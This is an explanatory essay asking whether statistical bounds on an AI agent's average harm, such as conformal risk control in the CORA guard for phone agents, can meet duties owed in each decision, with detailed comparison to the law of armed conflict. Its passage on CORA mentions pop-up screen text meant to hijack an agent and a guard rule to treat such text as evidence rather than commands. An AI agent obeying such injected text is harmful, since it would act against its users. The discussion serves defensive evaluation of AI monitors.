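# Can statistical guarantees on aggregate agent behavior satisfy obligations that attach to each decision?

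## A bounded error rate and a duty owed in every case

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending a message, moving money or changing a phone's settings. Agents make mistakes, and researchers have begun to offer guarantees in the form of mathematical proofs that harmful actions will stay below a chosen rate on average. But many legal and moral duties apply to each decision. An official must consider each application, and the law of armed conflict obliges an attacker to make certain checks before each attack, however well the previous ones went. Makers of office software and armed forces whose weapons pick their own targets both face the question of whether a proof about an average can satisfy such duties, though far more is at stake for the armed forces.

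*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), for example, offers such a guarantee for phone agents by placing a guard model between the agent and the phone. When the agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing, the guard scores its risk given what the user asked for. Proposals that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to another model, which recommends aborting, reconsidering or asking the user to confirm. The user chooses a harm budget. With a budget of 0.01, on average no more than 1 percent of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful.

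Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions under that guarantee, each affecting one person. The expected number of harmful actions is at most 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. So the agent may send about 100 people's money or private photos to the wrong place without violating the guarantee. Even 110 harmful actions would not refute it, because the limit applies to the average, which a single run can exceed. The guarantee does not show who will be harmed, or whether anyone or anything considered their situation before the agent acted.

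A *population-level guarantee* is a proved bound on the average rate of some error over many cases drawn from one source. A *per-decision duty* is an obligation that someone must meet in each decision, regardless of their record on other decisions. To *discharge* a duty is to do all that it requires. The question is whether a population-level guarantee can discharge a per-decision duty and, if not, how much it can contribute to discharging it.

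### The terms of the guarantee

A *loss* is a number that records how badly one case went. CORA's loss is 1 when the agent carries out a harmful action and 0 otherwise, so a mistaken transfer of a month's rent counts as much as an app permission granted by accident. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) instead records the harm an agent does before a monitor stops it. It bounds the "declared" loss, meaning the harm that someone decided to record, over a whole run of the agent, but sets no separate limit for any single step.

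CORA's formula also averages the loss over all proposals, including those the guard withholds, which have a loss of 0. If the guard stops half of 10,000 proposals, 100 harmful actions among the 5,000 that go ahead would still be within budget, even though they are 2 percent of the actions the agent takes. The gloss about "autonomous actions" is therefore accurate only when the guard lets nearly everything through, as in the example above.

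The *expected value* of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. If a loss is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that it is 1.

A *calibration set* is a set of labelled past cases that the designers use to set the threshold at which a system acts or holds back. These cases are a sample, and an unlucky sample gives a poor threshold. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, points out that the basic guarantee in this family of methods holds on average over the random draw of both the calibration cases and the new case.

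This method is called *conformal risk control*. Its proofs assume *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. *CARE* (2026) applies the method to summaries of medical documents and states the theorem. If the cases are exchangeable, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the system becomes more cautious, then the threshold can be set so that the expected loss on the next case is no higher than a chosen level α.

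### What a duty can demand

Some duties are met only if a particular result occurs. A courier who promises to deliver a vase intact has broken the promise if it arrives in pieces, however carefully he drove. If the operator of the phone agent owes every user freedom from harm, then each of the 100 harmful actions is a breach, and the guarantee is a forecast of how many breaches to expect. The operator can use that forecast to set aside compensation, but the guarantee comes close to discharging the duty only where the promised result is itself a rate, as in a supply contract that allows one defective part in a hundred. Even then, a bound on the expected rate leaves some chance that a batch will have more defects than the contract allows.

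Still, a low average error rate matters to a person who will face the danger only once. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), a paper on warning systems in robotics, uses the example of a driver alert. Collisions are rare and most drivers will not have more than one, so a bound on the chance of a missed warning is directly relevant to what each driver can expect. But the bound offers reassurance only in advance, and a driver whose alert failed has still not been warned.

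Other duties require effort. Lawyers call such a duty an *obligation of conduct*. For example, a surgeon must operate with proper care, but a patient's death does not by itself show a breach. The rule on verifying military targets is also an obligation of conduct. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the states negotiating the rule rejected a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military. Britain's delegation thought this was an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the final text requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify them.

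An error rate can be evidence of effort, because testing an agent and setting a strict error budget are things careful operators do. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, written after a lethal strike on a school in Iran, goes further, arguing that when armed forces build AI into the choice of targets, their duty to verify must include measures that ensure the system's accuracy and reliability. Testing would then be part of the required effort, but rarely all of it, because the effort owed also depends on what someone could have done in the case at hand. If an agent is about to send a large sum to an unknown account and asking the user would take two seconds, a good record on other transfers doesn't justify failing to ask.

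Some duties also require the decision-maker to exercise judgment by considering each case on its own facts before deciding it. Under a well-known rule of administrative law, officials with discretion may not commit in advance to how they will use it, because they could then not adjust to the individual case. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, Lieblich (2016) applies this idea to war and gives two reasons for it. The first is respect for the individual, whose own case deserves consideration. The second is that it leads to better decisions in the long run, since nobody can foresee every complicated situation well enough to settle it beforehand.

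A decision-maker can have a very low error rate and still never fulfil a duty to exercise judgment. If 99 of every 100 applicants for a benefit qualify, a clerk who approves every file unread is wrong 1 percent of the time. CORA's calculation allows the same thing. If 5 of 1,000 calibration actions are harmful, a guard that stops nothing has a calculated risk of (5 + 1) / 1,001, or about 0.6 percent. That is under the 1 percent budget, so the threshold goes to its maximum and every proposal passes. The guarantee is still valid, and would be even if the guard produced its scores at random. Feng and colleagues present this independence from score quality as a strength, which it is for a user who wants a cap on harm.

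CORA's guard does process the particular screen, the user's goal and the proposed action each time. One could argue that this amounts to considering the case, or is a good enough substitute, but that argument would have to rest on how the guard computes its scores, because the bound would be the same for a guard that ignored the screen.

### The duties of an attacker

Lawyers have worked out per-decision duties in most detail for armed conflict, and much of the argument about machines concerns *autonomous weapon systems*, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, stresses that the person who activates such a weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will strike, or where and when. The definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous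 Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not depend on AI and covers devices as simple as mines.

*Distinction* is the rule that an attacker may target only combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by its nature. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front can be one only while it is carrying them.

*Proportionality* is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Here, "expected" refers to the harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee from a particular attack in its circumstances, not, as a statistician might assume, an average over many attacks.

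*Precautions in attack* are the duties to verify targets, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel an attack that proves unlawful. Attackers must do what is feasible to meet these duties.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that these duties apply to each attack. What counts as one attack is less settled. The ICRC holds that each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object is a separate attack, but acknowledges that views differ. If a weapon strikes forty vehicles after a single activation, the duties apply either once or forty times, depending on the view taken.

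### Two positions

On one view, the law requires reasonable care, and a proven low error rate is the best evidence of it. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, defends the first claim in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He argues that attackers act on information that may be incomplete or wrong, and that the law does not hold them strictly liable for every civilian death. It requires them to make reasonable, good-faith assessments from what they knew or should have known. Nor is uncertainty unique to autonomous weapons, since circumstances can also change between the launch of a long-range conventional weapon and its detonation.

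If the standard is care, a statistical guarantee fits it fairly naturally. A commander with a proven bound on a weapon's error rate has better evidence than one who relies on experience and instinct, and few armies could state a comparable figure for their own soldiers. Requiring more than that proof might mean preferring a human process that kills more civilians.

Trumbull does not go that far. He imagines a drone that identifies armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He finds this legally problematic at first sight, and his remedy is for the commander to use the drone only at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and no closer than 500 feet to any school. The commander must therefore still exercise judgment, starting from the test figures. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*,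 defends a related claim, that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require a human to perform it. Weapons may one day do it as well as people, or better. This responds to those who insist on a human decision-maker, but on Jensen's account a person or machine must still complete the analysis, and a record of past performance is not obviously the same as completing it.

The opposing view is that the duty is to assess the case at hand, and a record of other cases is not such an assessment. Sari accepts that verification is an obligation of conduct but argues that it applies to the specific person or object under attack. Mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class, but that does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. The ICRC adds that a human must make the assessment, because the legal categories depend on context and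 values and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". Lieblich argues that programming an autonomous weapon binds its user's discretion in advance, which is a breach even when the result in a given case is good.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) objects to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. The law permits force against a legitimate target but does not require it, and a person can hold fire even when a strike would be lawful. An error rate that counts only unlawful strikes would leave out lawful strikes that a person might have chosen not to make.

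*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) describes a debate between people who would accept autonomous weapons if the results were good and people who would prohibit them regardless of results. The first position depends on technology that may not arrive, and the second, as Lieblich concedes, requires accepting that more deaths can be preferable to fewer merely because a machine took part in the process.

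The disagreement is also about who has a complaint. Suppose the operator in the 10,000-action example took every reasonable care, but nobody assessed the individual cases. If the operator owed only reasonable care, nobody has a complaint about a breach of duty, including the 100 people who were harmed. If the operator owed each person an assessment, all 10,000 have an equal complaint, including the 9,900 whom the agent left unharmed.

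## How conformal risk control limits an agent's average harm

A short calculation on past cases sets the threshold that keeps a phone agent within its harm budget. The calculation grew out of *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction attaches an error rate to the output of any predictor, good or bad. Its most common version, *split conformal prediction*, is the simplest way to see why the calculation works.

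### Split conformal prediction

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to images of colon tissue, which a model must sort into nine types. The doctor gets a list of possible types, such as "normal colon mucosa" and "cancer-associated stroma", instead of a single answer. The guarantee limits how often the true type is missing from the list. The method is called "split" because one part of the data trains the model and a separate calibration set determines how long the lists need to be.

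Suppose the calibration set has 99 images and the doctors will accept a miss rate of 10 percent. The designers score each image by how badly the model did on its true type, for instance 1 minus the probability the model gave that type. They take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new image, the list contains every type whose score is at or below the cut-off.

The true type is missing from the list only if its score is above the 90th-lowest of the 99 calibration scores, which would put it among the 10 highest of all 100 scores, counting the new one. If the images are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (ignoring ties), so the chance of a miss is 10 in 100. This chance doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, although a poor model produces longer lists.

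### From missing labels to other losses

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. In one example, software marks the polyp pixels in a gut image, and the loss is the fraction of the polyp it misses. Missing half a polyp counts half as much as missing all of it. Making the software readier to mark pixels can only reduce this loss, though it will also mark more healthy tissue.

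Let λ be the setting that controls caution, with higher values more cautious. Let L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) be the losses on n calibration cases at that setting, and let B be the largest possible loss. The designers choose a target α and then:

1. work out, for each setting λ, the total loss the system would have had on the n cases;
2. add B to the total, as though one more case had gone as badly as it could;
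3. divide by n + 1;
4. deploy the least cautious setting at which the result is no more than α.

In symbols, they choose the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then provably at most α, as long as the most cautious setting always keeps the loss at or below α.

To see why, suppose a designer could see the losses on all n + 1 cases, including the new one, and picked the least cautious setting at which the average loss is at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss equals that average. The real designer can't see the new case and so assumes its loss is B, the worst possible. This makes the real setting at least as cautious as the imagined one. Since more caution never raises the loss, the expected loss under the real setting is also at most α.

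The last step fails if extra caution can sometimes increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, whatever the target, such a loss can have an expected value arbitrarily close to B under the procedure. When the conditions hold, adding B makes the procedure only slightly more cautious than the target requires. If the cases are independent and their losses don't all jump at the same setting, the expected loss is at most 2B / (n + 1) below the target.

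### An example with 999 actions

For a phone agent's guard, the threshold works in the opposite direction, because raising it lets more actions through. CORA therefore uses the highest threshold that meets the target. CORA's loss is always 0 or 1, so B is 1.

With 999 calibration actions and a target of 1 percent, the threshold may let through at most 9 harmful calibration actions, since (9 + 1) / 1,000 is exactly 1 percent. A tenth harmful action would raise the result to 1.1 percent.

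Suppose that 40 of the 999 actions are harmful. The designers rank these 40 by risk score and set the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score. A new action can cause harm only if it is harmful and scores below the threshold, which would place it among the ten lowest-scoring harmful actions in the combined set of 1,000. The new action is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of causing harm is 10 in 1,000.

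The quality of the scores determines how much useful work the guard lets through. If the guard is good, nearly all the harmful actions score higher than nearly all the harmless ones, so the threshold can be set above most of the harmless ones. If the scores are random, the tenth-lowest of the 40 harmful actions will be about a quarter of the way up the full ranking, so the guard will stop roughly three-quarters of everything the agent proposes.

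Very low targets require a lot of data. With n labelled cases, even a threshold that lets through no harmful calibration actions has a calculated risk of 1 / (n + 1), so a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 cases. With only 999, no threshold meets that target, and the procedure uses its most cautious setting, which for a guard means stopping every action.

Feng and colleagues report that their unguarded phone agent takes about 20 seconds per step. At that speed, one agent would have to run continuously for nearly eight months to produce a million steps, and a person labelling one step a minute would need about eight working years to finish. The threshold would then depend on the single lowest-scoring harmful action in the set, so one wrong label could move it.

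### CORA's guard and its tests

CORA's guard is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. An added layer turns the model's internal state into a risk score between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues trained the guard on 1,588 labelled steps, giving extra weight to the harmful ones.

The designers also fix the user's goal at the start and have the guard treat any text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction, in case a pop-up contains commands meant to hijack the agent. Calibration to a 5 percent budget put the threshold at 0.378 without this measure and 0.952 with it. The better scores let the designers allow more actions for the same budget.

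The study used separate tasks for training, calibration and testing. It also kept the steps of each run together, because each tap leads to the next, so neighbouring steps are not independent. This prevents near-copies of a calibration run from appearing in the test data, but it doesn't make the steps within a run exchangeable.

The main test used a new benchmark called Phone-Harm, with 150 hazardous tasks and 150 harmless ones. In a third of the hazardous tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, text on the screen is meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest, the agent could make a harmful mistake on an innocent request. People wrote the tasks independently of the calibration data, which makes the benchmark a demanding test of the guard. However, the theorem does not cover the results, because the test cases come from a different source than the calibration data.

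An automated judge, which Feng and colleagues checked against human labels, decided which steps were harmful. For two of the three kinds of hazard, it was instructed to call a step harmless if the evidence was insufficient, which probably lowers the measured harm rates somewhat.

In a trial on 1,075 held-out actions, the guard allowed 89.95 percent of them. The harmful actions it allowed made up 2.42 percent of all proposed actions, below the 5 percent limit set for the trial.

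Another trial added the second model, which handles the actions that the guard rejects. At the same threshold, 93.30 percent of proposed actions went ahead. The harmful actions that went ahead made up 5.67 percent of all proposed actions, which exceeded the budget. If both trials used the same 1,075 actions, as seems likely from the matching sample sizes, about 36 more actions went ahead than before, about 35 of them harmful.

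Feng and colleagues conclude that CORA meets its risk target on held-out data. The guard met the target in the first trial, but the two models together did not meet it at this threshold. The theorem covers only the decision whose losses went into the calibration. If another component can release actions after the guard has stopped them, the designers need to calibrate the whole system and check that its loss still falls as the threshold becomes stricter.

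On the 150 hazardous tasks, harmful actions that went ahead made up 4.37 percent of all steps. The reported "Goal Achievement Rate" of 79.80 percent counts steps that went ahead, not tasks completed. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, the agent completed 8 of 20 with CORA and 6 of 20 without it. That sample is too small to show much more than that CORA did not severely reduce the agent's ability to complete tasks.

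### Harm among the actions that go ahead

The 4.37 percent is a share of all steps, including those the guard stopped. Among the steps that went ahead, 5.34 percent were harmful. Without a guard, the figures for AutoGLM, the agent that CORA wraps, were 3.58 percent of all steps and 6.42 percent of those that went ahead. So the guard appears to increase harm as a share of all steps but reduce it as a share of steps that went ahead. The unguarded agent's share of all steps was low because it went ahead with only 44 percent of them.

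The harm rate also depends on the mix of tasks. When Feng and colleagues add the 150 harmless tasks to the calculation, CORA's rate falls from 4.37 to 2.19 percent, although the guard is no better at catching harmful actions.

Since CORA's budget covers all proposals, the limit on the rate among executed actions is the budget divided by the share of proposals that go ahead. With a budget of 1 percent, that gives:

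| Proposals that go ahead | Highest expected harm rate among them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% |

The guard with random scores blocked three-quarters of the agent's proposals, regardless of whether they were harmful. About 4 percent of all the proposals were harmful, so about 4 percent of the actions that went ahead were harmful too, the same as with no guard. The system met its 1 percent budget only because the agent carried out fewer actions. Blocking harmless proposals does not help someone whose money the agent has just moved.

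The standard theorem of conformal risk control cannot be applied directly to the rate of harm among executed actions, because that rate can rise as the guard becomes stricter. If 200 actions go ahead and 4 are harmful, the rate is 2 percent. If a stricter threshold then stops 100 of the harmless ones, the rate doubles to 4 percent. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes the same obstacle for language models that may decline to answer.

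*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two fixes that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed for such losses. One replaces each case's loss with its highest loss at the current setting or any more cautious one. The guarantee then holds for any number of cases, but the system can become extremely cautious.

The repair doesn't help here. To express the target as an average loss, the designers can assign a loss of 1 − α to each harmful action that goes ahead and −α to each harmless one that does, and require an average of zero or less. But a stricter threshold might stop any harmless action, which would make its loss zero. The repair therefore raises every negative loss to zero, and the only setting left is to stop every action.

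The other repair averages the losses first and then takes the worst average at the current setting or any more cautious one. It is less severe, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows, so it gives no definite bound for 999 cases.

### The luck of the calibration set

The guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration set, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. If many companies each drew their own 999 actions and set their own thresholds, the theorem would limit the average harm rate across them. A real company draws one calibration set, and its users are subject to the resulting threshold.

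In the example with 999 actions, if the draws are independent and no scores tie, the finished system's true harm rate follows a *Beta distribution* with a mean of 1 percent. About 46 percent of companies would end up with a true rate above 1 percent, and about 7 percent with one above 1.5 percent, without having made any mistake. No company could tell from its calibration result alone whether its true rate was above 1 percent.

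Performance varies more from one calibrated system to another when the calibration set is smaller. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) considers 100 calibration cases and a target of 90 percent coverage, meaning that the predicted range should contain the true answer 90 percent of the time. About 46 percent of the calibrated systems fall short of 90 percent coverage, and about 10 percent fall short of 86 percent.

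Kladny and colleagues find the same problem with their tissue images. The target was 90 percent coverage, but with only 10 calibration images, coverage fell below 85 percent in 19 percent of calibrations. With 200 images, it never fell that low. They argue that the standard guarantee assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, whereas a hospital would calibrate once, or rarely, and then treat many patients.

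Conformal risk control limits harm only on average over the calibration sets that the designers might have drawn, so one system, calibrated once, can exceed the limit for as long as it runs. Descriptions of the guarantee can easily hide this. In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) use conformal risk control to decide when a language model should hand a request to a more conservative model or a human expert. They write in their summary that the "long-run frequency" of undesirable events will stay within the user's quota, but this is correct only as an average over calibration sets.

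More calibration data reduces the problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated their polyp experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 calibration images each time and a target of 10 percent. The average loss was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In an image-labelling experiment with 30,000 calibration images and a target of 5 percent, the standard deviation was 0.11 points. Some of this variation comes from the limited number of test images, so the true rates vary less than this.

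### Guarantees for the system actually deployed

Designers can also ask for a guarantee about the particular system they have calibrated. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) defines one in which the system's true risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. If α is 1 percent and δ is 10 percent, a company has at least a 90 percent chance of calibrating a system whose true harm rate is at most 1 percent.

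For each setting, the designers calculate an upper confidence bound on the risk, which the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. They then choose the least cautious setting for which this bound and the bounds at all more cautious settings are below α.

For losses of 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend an exact calculation from the *binomial distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible number of harmful actions in a sample. With 999 calibration actions, the threshold may now let through at most 5 harmful ones instead of 9, because 5 give an upper bound on the true rate of about 0.93 percent and 6 would give about 1.05 percent. The average true rate across companies drops to 0.6 percent, so most of them stop more actions than a 1 percent limit requires.

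The size of the margin depends heavily on the formula. Bates and colleagues also present a simpler bound, *Hoeffding's inequality*, though only as an illustration. It adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate. For 999 cases and a δ of 10 percent, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, more than three times the budget.

Even the exact method requires many labelled cases to meet a low target. To show with 90 percent confidence that the rate of harm is at most one in a million, the designers would need about 2.3 million labelled cases, with no harmful action among those let through.

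Both forms use much the same procedure. The designers count errors on past cases, and they leave a larger margin if the guarantee is about their own system. Hulsman shows that, for losses of 0 or 1, upper-confidence-bound calibration gives the same prediction sets as split conformal prediction with its cut-off adjusted to meet this stronger guarantee.

This stronger guarantee can also cover the rate among executed actions. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that does not require the loss to fall as caution increases. For each candidate threshold, the designers test the hypothesis that the true risk is above the target. They calculate a *p-value*, an upper limit on the probability of a calibration result at least this good if that hypothesis were true. If the p-value is small enough, they reject the hypothesis and accept the threshold.

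Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance, so the method has to correct for this. One way is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. Another is to test them in an order fixed in advance, starting with those most likely to pass, and stop at the first failure. Either way, the probability of accepting any threshold whose risk is above the target is at most δ. The designers can then deploy whichever accepted threshold allows the most actions.

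To limit the rate of harm among executed actions, the test counts only the calibration actions that pass the threshold. Suppose again that the target is 1 percent and δ is 10 percent. If 900 actions pass, at most 4 may be harmful, and if 500 pass, at most 1 may be. If fewer than 230 pass, the threshold fails even when none is harmful, because so few actions can't rule out a rate above 1 percent. A guard can therefore no longer meet its budget by stopping nearly everything, as the guard with random scores did. About 4 percent of the actions that guard executes are harmful at every threshold, so the test would most likely reject every threshold.

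Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that could abstain. They used 5,000 calibration images, a limit of 15 percent on errors among the answers given, and a δ of 10 percent. To meet the limit, the classifier has to abstain on some images. For some combinations of model and target, no threshold passes and the method gives no guarantee.

All of these methods set the threshold before deployment. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a method that updates it during use, for a language model that works inside one organisation and whose answers can be checked. The method tracks the evidence that each candidate threshold is safe, and at every step it uses the most permissive threshold that the evidence supports so far. The bound applies to the error rate among the actions taken in that one deployment and holds at every moment of the run. It assumes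 that risk rises steadily with the model's score.

The bound also allows some excess over the target, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of actions taken. After 10,000 actions, the allowance is a tenth of what it was after 100. It is largest at the start, when the organisation has the least experience of how the system behaves.

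## Why an average says little about a single case

CORA's harm budget limits the rate of harm across all the actions a phone agent proposes. Someone making one payment cares about the chance that this payment goes wrong, which can be very different from the overall rate. A duty owed in each decision likewise concerns the individual case.

Let X stand for the features of a case, meaning everything the system has on record when it decides, and let Y stand for the outcome that becomes known later. L(X, Y) is the loss. A *marginal guarantee* holds on average over all cases:

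E[L(X, Y)] ≤ α.

A *conditional guarantee* holds for cases with given features:

E[L(X, Y) | X = x] ≤ α for every x.

E is the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". For a method that predicts a list or a range, the loss is 1 when the true answer is missing from the prediction and 0 otherwise. The marginal guarantee then limits the probability of a miss across all cases, and the conditional guarantee limits it among cases with features x.

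*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between marginal and conditional guarantees with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 mmHg. Under a 95 percent marginal guarantee, the doctor's ranges are right for 95 percent of the patients who might come to the clinic. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients. A conditional guarantee rules this out because it applies separately to each combination of age, family history and symptoms.

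A conditional guarantee is as close as a bound of this kind comes to the single case, but it is still about a rate. Among patients with identical records, it allows 5 percent to get a wrong range, and it doesn't account for unrecorded facts.

### How an average hides a minority

The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates in each group, with each group's share of the cases as its weight. Good results in a large group can therefore offset very bad ones in a small group. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of skin diagnosis where 95 percent of the patients are white and 5 percent are black. The software lists possible diagnoses, with a guarantee of 90 percent coverage. For 10,000 patients, the guarantee is compatible with these figures:

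| Patients | Number | Coverage | Lists without the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,500 | 92% | 760 |
| Black | 500 | 62% | 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 90.5% | 950 |

Black patients make up 5 percent of all patients but get 20 percent of the faulty lists. Even if every Black patient got a faulty list, overall coverage could stay at 90 percent if coverage for white patients was just under 95 percent.

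Cases also differ in difficulty. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, imagine a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90 percent of patients and hard in the rest. Software that covers only the easy cases can reach 90 percent coverage, but it fails where a doctor most needs help.

Mehrtens and colleagues measured how coverage varied by condition in HAM10K, a set of skin images covering seven conditions. They trained five neural networks, calibrated each one on ten random samples of 500 images and averaged the results. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above target only for ordinary moles and below target for the other six conditions. Those six include melanoma, so the software was less reliable for patients with a dangerous cancer than for patients with harmless moles.

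In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, Vellore and Jha (2026) found severe coverage gaps in small language models that classify text. One test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions. For BERT-tiny, a model with about 4 million parameters, coverage over all questions stayed close to the target. But the model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false", and coverage for those questions was far too low.

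Another test, CoLA, asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. Overall coverage was slightly below target, but coverage for the unacceptable sentences fell to zero at every permitted error rate above 25 percent. A user who accepted errors in 30 percent of cases would have got a wrong result for every unacceptable sentence.

Coverage can fall well below the target even for a group that isn't small. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes of about equal size. With a 90 percent target and one threshold for all classes, coverage was only 65.8 percent for a class of audio equipment, the lowest of the 300 classes examined.

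### Why no method can promise the same rate for every case

No useful method can provide the conditional guarantee in place of the average one without assumptions about the source of the cases, as Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014. Barber and colleagues restate the result for predictions of a number, such as a drop in blood pressure. If exact features practically never repeat, and a method meets the conditional guarantee for every possible source, then the expected length of the ranges it predicts is infinite.

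*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof. Suppose a method promises 90 percent coverage for each patient, whatever the source of the patients. Take any record x and any outcome y, however absurd, such as a drop of 500 mmHg. Now imagine an altered source that matches the real one, except that one time in a billion it produces a patient with record x and outcome y. The argument then runs as follows:

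1. In the altered source, practically every patient with exactly the record x has the outcome y, because the real source almost never produces that exact record.
2. The promise covers the altered source too, so the range for x must include y with a probability of at least 90 percent.
3. A set of 1,000 patients from the altered source contains the exceptional patient with a probability of at most one in a million. Without that patient, the set looks just like one from the real source.
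4. The method therefore gives almost the same results for the real source, and its range for x must include y there as well, with a probability of at least 90 percent minus one in a million.

The small difference disappears as the exception is made rarer. Since y could be any outcome, the range must include each possible outcome at least 90 percent of the time. A method that meets the guarantee can do no better than to give a range containing every outcome nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time. None of the past cases matched the new one exactly, so they can't rule out that it is an exception.

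The same reasoning applies to an agent's guard if y is "harmful". Suppose a guard comes with a guarantee that, for each possible proposal on each possible screen, the chance of a harmful action going ahead is at most 1 percent. The guard would have to stop practically every new proposal at least 99 percent of the time, since that exact proposal might always be harmful.

The theorem also rules out a method that gives short ranges when the source is orderly and long ones only when it isn't. Any method whose guarantee holds for all sources gives uninformative ranges even for the orderly ones.

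The result does not rule out methods that assume similar patients have similar outcomes. If that assumption holds, a method can learn about one patient from others with nearly the same record, and coverage for each patient can approach the target as the data grow. But calibration cases alone can't establish that similar patients always have similar outcomes. The theorem also does not apply when the features take only a few values, such as blood types, because each value then appears many times in the calibration set.

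Human officials who judge a case from experience rely on that assumption too. But the theorem limits only what anyone can infer from other cases. Someone can still investigate the case at hand, for example by phoning the person who is supposed to receive a payment.

### Protecting every group above a certain size

Barber and colleagues therefore consider a weaker requirement, that the error rate be at most *a* in every group that makes up at least a share *d* of all cases. Some rare kinds of patient might still get poor predictions, but no large group could.

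A crude way to keep the error rate at or below a in any group that makes up at least a fraction d of all cases is to keep the overall error rate at or below a × d. The errors within a group can't outnumber the errors overall, so they affect at most a × d of all cases. The group makes up at least d of all cases, so its error rate is at most (a × d) / d = a. If a is 10 percent and d is 5 percent, the overall error rate must be at most 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half a percent.

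Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method does better. Any method's ranges must be, on average, about as long as the shortest ranges with an overall error rate of a × d, though methods that sometimes return an empty range at random can do slightly better. If outcomes follow a bell curve around the prediction, ranges that miss half a percent of cases are about 70 percent longer than ranges that miss 10 percent. The smallest usable calibration set also grows, from 9 cases to 199.

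The requirement is so hard to meet because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of forming. Suppose the ranges miss 1,000 of 10,000 patients. No two patients have exactly the same record, so a list of records can single out 500 of the 1,000. Those 500 form a group that contains 5 percent of all patients and has an error rate of 100 percent. To keep the error rate at 10 percent or less in every group of 500, the ranges may miss no more than 50 of the 10,000 patients, which is again half a percent. Nobody could write the list in advance, but a method that makes no assumptions can't rule out that some pattern in the records picks out the same people.

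### Separate thresholds for groups chosen in advance

The task is manageable when the designers name the groups beforehand. If the groups don't overlap, the designers can apply the usual threshold rule to each group separately, using only that group's calibration cases. A new case from a group is still exchangeable with that group's calibration cases, so the guarantee holds within the group. Statisticians call this method *Mondrian* conformal prediction.

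The groups can also be defined by the true answer, such as "melanoma". The true answer for a new image is unknown, so the software compares the image with the calibration images for each possible answer in turn.

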